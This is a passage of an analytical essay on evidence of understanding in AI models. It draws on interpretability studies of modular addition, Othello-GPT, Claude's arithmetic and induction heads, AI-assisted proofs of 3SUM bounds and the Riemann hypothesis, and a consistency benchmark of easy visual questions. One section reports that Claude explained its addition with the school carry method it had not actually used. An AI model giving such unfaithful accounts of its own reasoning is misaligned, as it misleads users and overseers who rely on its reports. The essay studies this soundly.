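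An accurate probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to find their way. An intervention gives stronger evidence because researchers change the activity and check whether the system's behaviour changes as it should if the activity means what they think it does. In Pearl's terms, this tests for a cause rather than the association that a probe finds.

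*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes work by Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet that used both kinds of evidence. Researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or received a picture of it. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge, so it did not represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum, Claude steered every conversation to the bridge and, when asked about its own physical form, said that it was the bridge. The pattern can therefore change what the model writes. But the model never reaches such an extreme state on its own, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what the pattern does at ordinary strength.

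### A network that adds by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues give the most complete account of a learned procedure. They trained a one-layer network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 is 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and eventually got nearly all the others right.

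To add *a* and *b*, the network treats each number as a turn around a circle. With w = 2πk/113, where k sets how fast the circle turns, it does the following:

1. It represents *a* by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and *b* in the same way.
2. It combines the two turns with the school formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar formula for the sine.
3. For every possible answer *c*, it turns back by *c* and calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1, the highest possible value, if the turn ends where it began, which happens when *c* is the correct answer.
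4. It repeats this with five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

A turn of 126 steps ends at the same place as a turn of 13, so the position on the circle gives the remainder. The network needs several speeds because one speed does not separate the answers well. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer 13 would score 1 and the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998. With the network's five speeds, weighted equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

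Nanda and colleagues noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves, then tested their explanation by intervening. Removing any one of the five speeds from the network's output made its predictions much worse. Removing everything except those speeds cut the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70%. The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the main processing layer with values from simple formulas of sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy did not change. A memorized table of sums could not explain these results.

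The same methods showed how the procedure developed. During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised sums. Over the next 8,000, it built the circular procedure, but its performance on new sums stayed poor until training began to clear away the memorised answers. This is the case Millière and Rathkopf cite as an example of competence hidden by low scores.

Researchers can also miss a procedure because they look for it in the wrong form. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use a messy mixture of nearly every possible wave. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the researchers' method of analysis, which suits addition. A different analysis reveals a tidy method that turns multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 4 = 3⁶, which is 1 on that clock.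 Failure to find a neat mechanism is therefore weak evidence that a network has none.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Unlike modular addition, where each sum has a fixed answer, a game requires a player to keep track of a changing situation. In Othello, each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds a square. Yet Othello-GPT, which was trained only on such lists, almost always makes legal moves.

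Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained probes to read from Othello-GPT's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Small neural networks used as probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at best, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

The researchers then altered the activity until the probe's output changed for one square, for instance from a white disc to a black one, and compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves in the altered position. Across 1,000 positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered position, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Those positions could not have appeared in training, so the network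 must have been working out moves from the altered board.

A sceptic could still doubt that the network represents the board. Beckmann and Queloz consider a comparison with a climate model, whose numbers contain enough information to locate a jet stream although nothing in the program represents one. Similarly, a complex probe might be working out the board from information that the network never combines into a board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, weakened this objection by training linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% when linear probes had to read whether a disc was black or white. Adding a single pattern to the network's activity could then change its representation of who owned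 a disc, and reduced the errors in predicted moves from 2.72 to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the layout of the board.

The network does not always seem to need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often represented the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Simpler clues may be enough when few squares are empty. But changing the network's representation of the board still changed its predicted moves late in the game, so it was probably using both the board and simpler clues.

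A network can represent the board accurately without having a neat method of working it out. Beckmann and Queloz describe later research that found many local rules in Othello-GPT. One updates particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares already have discs. Other parts of the network track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage. A person would apply one rule about trapped discs everywhere on the board, and on a larger board too, whereas a network with separate rules for separate squares might have to learn the larger board from scratch.

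*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, provides evidence of something closer to planning than a record of the present position. They found that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents the best moves later in the game and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Stricter accounts of agency require this kind of internal state, although the evidence concerns only chess.

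### Good predictions from a bad map

A network can pass a probe and still lack a coherent picture of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, the networks usually found the shortest route, and their activity appeared to encode the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers above other streets. When the researchers introduced detours, the networks' route planning broke down.

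Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to explain how a nearly perfect score can hide such a bad map. Players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full, and each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that chooses columns at random has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because so few columns are full. The researchers propose two tests that look further ahead:

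- Compression: if two routes end at the same corner, the network should allow the same onward journeys from both.
- Distinction: if two routes end at different corners, the network should recognise journeys that are possible from one and not from the other.

The random program fails the distinction test completely, because it treats every position alike.

These networks failed when they had to take a detour, so their poor map is consistent with the theorem that sufficiently capable agents contain a world model.

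*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity. The network accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a few examples of the forces on planets. A network that already relied on Newton's law should have learned to predict forces easily, but this one predicted them badly. The formulas that best fitted its force predictions made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

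They also repeatedly trained Othello networks on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board. The networks tended to treat two positions alike if both allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were in different places. The interventions showed that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board can affect its moves, but such a network may not rely on that representation when it learns something new.

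The network in the orbit experiment may still have learned something general. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits accurately without a theory of force, and the network may have found similar regularities. Brief further training might also fail to draw on something the network had learned. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the result, since *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that forces failed to emerge even after training on 20 billion tokens. The experiment is good evidence against the specific claim that predicting orbits accurately requires Newton's law.

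### How Claude added 36 and 59

Large language models also learn arithmetic, but their methods look less tidy than rotation around a circle. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. In Beckmann and Queloz's summary, one path through the network estimated the sum at about 92, while others worked out its final digits. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the paths together gave the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found a similar collection of simple rules in other language models and called it a "bag of heuristics". Some of these rules identify the range that contains the answer, and others determine whether it is even or what its last digit is.

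An estimate that is off by less than five, combined with the correct last digit, determines the answer to any sum of whole numbers. If both parts work for numbers that the model has not seen together, it has a general procedure, though one unlike a person's. If many of the model's rules cover only certain ranges of numbers, it has a set of narrow procedures and should be less accurate outside those ranges.

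When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the one, and then add the tens. That method is correct, but Claude had not used it. Claude probably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but learned to add by becoming better at predicting answers. Training did not require its explanation to match its calculation.

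This is a reason to be cautious about the rules that models state for ARC puzzles, and about any test that treats a model's explanation as a record of its reasoning. It matters less for models that write out intermediate steps before answering, because the answer can depend on those steps. To check whether it does, researchers would have to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

### Rules that work with any content

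Some mechanisms in language models do not depend on particular facts. Beckmann and Queloz describe one called an induction head. If "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later, a model can use this mechanism to predict "Jordan". One component marks "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael". When "Michael" reappears, a later component finds the marked word and raises its probability of being predicted next. The same mechanism continues a repeated string of random tokens, so it cannot be a stored association between two names.

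Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism that could follow an abstract pattern in new material, a more demanding task than copying a sequence. They gave language models examples of a pattern such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. A prompt might contain "lup dax lup" and "fep wug fep", then "mib tov", which the model should complete with "mib". In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, they identified components that work in three stages. Early components replace each word with its role in the pattern, A or B. Middle ones predict the next role, and late ones find the word that fills it. The researchers supported this account by transferring activity between prompts and by disabling the components.

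These mechanisms resemble the symbols of algebra, because the same steps apply whatever fills the roles. They are evidence against the view that language models can only match familiar words. But ABA is much simpler than most of the letter-string puzzles, and the experiments do not show that models use these mechanisms to solve the puzzles.

A general mechanism may also have to compete with others. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that found some components that respond to an argument's form, whatever its subject, and others that respond to whether its content is plausible. The second kind can override the first, so that a model rejects a valid argument about apples because one premise is the absurd claim that all vegetation is an institution. This could explain why the models Wu and colleagues tested did better at logic when more of the premises were true.

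In at least one model, researchers have partly separated memory from more general processing. Merullo and colleagues measured how much small changes to different weights raised the model's average error over many inputs. Beckmann and Queloz report that removing the weights that mattered little on average damaged the model's ability to recite texts and recall facts, but largely preserved its logical reasoning.

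### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use these findings to distinguish three grades of understanding. Each consists in seeing connections, but the connections differ.

| Grade | What the system connects | Supporting finding | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different ways of referring to one thing | Claude's pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge | The pattern may not match the human concept |
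| State of the world | Concepts, in a record of facts that may change | Othello-GPT's board | Local rules produce much of the board, and the network may bypass it late in the game |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule or procedure | Addition by turning around a circle | The network is tiny and does only one task |

Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish crystallised understanding, which a system acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which it forms when it meets a new kind of problem. The addition network has only crystallised understanding, since its weights no longer change. They thought language models were usually poor at fluid understanding and cited ARC, where the best models have since done far better. Yang and colleagues' mechanism shows one way a model with fixed weights could pick up a rule from its prompt.

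A single model can have all three grades and still answer many questions by recall or crude rules. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare the model to a large committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. People also use rules of thumb, but they think people are better at overriding them and looking for one principle that covers many cases. They conclude that finding a good mechanism in a model does not justify trusting the model as one would trust a person with the same understanding, because a different mechanism may produce the next answer.

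That is a sound objection to relying on a model in unfamiliar cases, but a weaker one to saying that the model understands anything, since understanding in the working sense comes in degrees. Researchers can measure how often the better mechanism determines the answer by disabling it on a wide sample of questions and counting how many answers change.

### Concepts that researchers bring with them

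A probe can find only what researchers train it to find, and they usually begin with human concepts. The first Othello probes looked for black and white because people describe the board that way, which made the network's representation of the board seem more complicated than it was. Researchers can also find a human concept in a network and wrongly assume the network relies on it. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can sometimes decode a feature or mechanism from a large network even though it contributes little to what the network does. Interventions reduce this risk, especially when researchers state in advance which answers should change and which should stay the same.

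Detailed explanations are easiest to obtain in the cases that are least informative about today's leading models. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one layer that performs one kind of sum. The studies of Claude covered particular patterns and prompts in models from 2024, and newer models may add numbers or represent landmarks differently.

Even with a complete description of the addition network, people who accept every measurement that Nanda and colleagues made could still disagree about the word "understanding". In the working sense, one could say that the network understands only sums on a 113-hour clock. Beckmann and Queloz credit it with grasping a principle, because one procedure replaced thousands of memorised facts. Searle could reply that he might multiply the same sines and cosines by hand in his locked room without knowing that he was adding.

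## Unsolved problems and easy questions

Some of the best evidence about the leading models, whose workings are still hard to explain, comes from problems that nobody had solved before. A model cannot recall the answer to such a problem, although its training data may contain the methods, so success is hard to explain without real ability. Failure shows very little, because nearly every capable mathematician has failed too.

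### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. In the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9, for example, −7, 2 and 5 do. The standard method takes time proportional to n² for a list of n numbers, so doubling the list multiplies the time by four. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and its standard method takes time proportional to n³. Computer scientists had made both methods slightly faster but had never lowered the exponents, and most believed the conjectures that nobody could. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, contains a draft from about two years earlier that describes both conjectures as widely believed and probably true. Both had turned out to be false by the time the draft was published.

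In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP from 3 to 2.9995. Doubling a 3SUM list multiplies the time by about 3.998 instead of 4, which is too small a gain to matter in practice but enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, made it easier to read, and worked out further consequences.

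Computer scientists already knew how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into the problem of multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. They had used these conversions to argue that the table problem must be hard, since a fast method for it would also speed up the other two. Claude found a fast method by taking a multiplication algorithm that Coppersmith published in 1982, based on a 1981 identity of Schönhage's, and leaving out steps needed only for the unwanted entries.

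All the main ingredients had therefore been published, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. But the prevailing view was that no such algorithm existed, so Claude did more than repeat it. The result is good evidence that Claude can make a known technique work on a problem where experts had not, though the technique and the problem come from neighbouring parts of computer science.

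Vassilevska Williams later tested how much the general approach mattered. She gave two publicly available models (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5) three documents: Coppersmith's paper, a paper stating some related conjectures, and unpublished notes from 2023 on her group's failed attempts. Each model refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. With one more prompt, each found the algorithm that settles 3SUM and shortest paths. Without the notes, neither model refuted the conjectures in three tries.

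This suggests that choosing the approach was the hard part, at least for these models. The experiment included only one run per model with the notes, and she already knew which old paper to give them. If the model that made the original discovery had no such hints, it did considerably more than these two.

In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm for whole numbers that takes about five pages to explain. A fairly simple solution existed all along, so part of the difficulty may have been that few people thought it worth looking for one.

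### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the limit below which primes are counted. For a limit of a million, the square root is 1,000.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification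 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the steps.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's account of the work. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument about a related problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That argument uses repeated roots, such as x = 1 in (x − 1)². Mathematicians can detect these by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified problem, and he guided the work to a similar situation for whole numbers. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude proposed the length of a chain of constructions that stands in for the repeated roots. Alpöge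 expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

Carrying an argument into a setting that lacks one of its main ingredients requires much farther transfer than the 3SUM result did. But Alpöge supplied a good part of the analogy, so the proof is stronger evidence that Claude can develop an analogy in a difficult setting than that it can choose a fruitful one alone. The evidence about who did what also comes mainly from the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude.

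Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude did not succeed, though it produced a new related result. Alpöge's guidance may explain the later success, but there was also more work to build on by then. His timeline runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to the proof on 16 November.

Large-scale search also makes it harder to assign credit for a proof. If a program checks each step, a system can try many arguments and keep only those that work. Blind search would still be hopeless, because even with only ten choices at each step there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs of 100 steps. Something in the system must therefore pick out the promising ones. But the finished proof doesn't show how often the system went wrong before it succeeded.

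Knowing that a proof is correct also doesn't show how well anyone understands it. A 76,000-line version, less than 1% of the original length, followed on 25 November, but an explanation for human readers was taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, that still relies on thirteen unproved statements. Philosophers who tie understanding to seeing how things are connected would want to know whether Claude can say which parts of the proof matter and why, which Lean's checkers can't do even though they accept every line.

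Another worry is selection, since most failed attempts, unlike successes, don't make the news. Mowshowitz quotes a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky accepts that AI might earlier have been solving whichever famous problems were easy for it, but notes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Forecasters had expected a solution around 2035. Because people had singled out the problem beforehand, it is unlikely that anyone chose the example to suit the conclusion, but one problem is still little evidence of what share of such problems Claude could solve.

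### An exam of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models get easy questions right every time, whereas an open problem needs to be solved only once. One question shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions are grouped into 136 families, each with a question and three close variants, and 58% include an image. Eighteen models tried each question six times without tools.

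If a model gets a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, are all correct is

*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) ÷ 360.

The family score multiplies this figure across the four variants. If a model gets three variants right on all six attempts and the fourth on five of six, it is correct on 23 of 24 attempts, or 96%, but its family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × ⅓, or 33%.

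The table shows the five best models and Anthropic's best:

| Model | One attempt (%) | Four attempts at a question, all right (%) | Four attempts at all four variants, all right (%) | Same standard, vision families only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 73.9 |
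| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 62.4 |

The top five models averaged 86% on whole families. A model with an independent 97% chance on every attempt would get all sixteen attempts right only about 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's score hardly falls between one attempt and four, so it nearly always fails the same few questions.

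Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely lack the underlying capability, because they solve nearly every family at least once in sixteen attempts. That standard is generous, since a model could meet it with a lucky guess or a shortcut that happens to work on one variant.

These scores do not measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel had missed it. They also looked for failures that would seem absurd. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the questions were finished, so the researchers could not have chosen the questions to make those models fail.

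People make mistakes on these questions too. Four people tried the original question in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right. This figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of the four solved. Across all 315 candidate questions, people scored 80.3%. The best models are therefore probably more accurate than a typical person on a single attempt. How consistent people would be is unknown, because each person tried a question only once and nobody tried the variants. Human errors are also partly systematic. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who got causal questions wrong and then saw them again gave moderately consistent answers.

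People and models also do badly on different types of question. Across 19 types, their accuracies had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. On a question about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

A language model attributed 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers to errors in visual perception, most often misjudged positions or directions or miscounted objects. A second language model agreed on the cause in 84% of cases. The two weakest models gave about a third of the wrong answers, so the best models may have a different mix of errors. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical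 and procedural questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

### What uneven ability shows

Miscounting the mugs in a picture doesn't show that a system fails to understand mathematics, because counting them requires vision, which isn't needed to prove a theorem. People who can do advanced mathematics can normally count mugs too, but the order in which people find tasks difficult is a poor guide to which tasks depend on the same ability in a model. The conditions were also very different, since the exam allowed one reply without tools, while Alpöge and Claude worked for weeks and could check their proof by computer.

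A sceptic can still hold that the systems have no unified understanding, only a collection of separate skills like the "motley mix" that Beckmann and Queloz describe. The best support for this view is the 8% of wrong answers in which the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. Counterfactual variants revealed the same weakness in older models, and better vision would not fix it. But the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families even when every attempt had to be right, so there are few failures outside images to support the sceptic's view.

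Another possibility is that the systems do understand, but with gaps in perception and reliability. The difference between text and images fits this view, and so do the results of *StateSight* (2026), another test with images, where the most common type of error was misreading or wrongly reconstructing the picture. Many failures are also isolated. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually had trouble with only one variant and got the other three right every time. Some smaller models worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer, much as a competent English speaker might say "I swimmed".

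Researchers could test this explanation by replacing each picture with an accurate description in words. If a model then answered correctly, its mistake was in seeing the mugs rather than counting them. Unreliability is harder to discount as evidence against understanding, because understanding in the working sense should extend at least to close variants of a question. A model that fails one variant in four understands the matter less well than one that fails none.

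It seems most accurate to ascribe understanding domain by domain, and to treat poor perception as the likely reason that models do worse in some domains than in others. On this view, the two proofs are strong evidence that Claude understands parts of mathematics, but they aren't evidence of how well it understands pictures. It is hard to decide where a domain ends. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three variants combined. If researchers could redraw the domain to leave out whichever variant a model fails, the claim that it understands the rest would predict nothing. They need to define the domain before the test, for example as counting up to twenty partly hidden objects in a photograph, and then count every failure within it.
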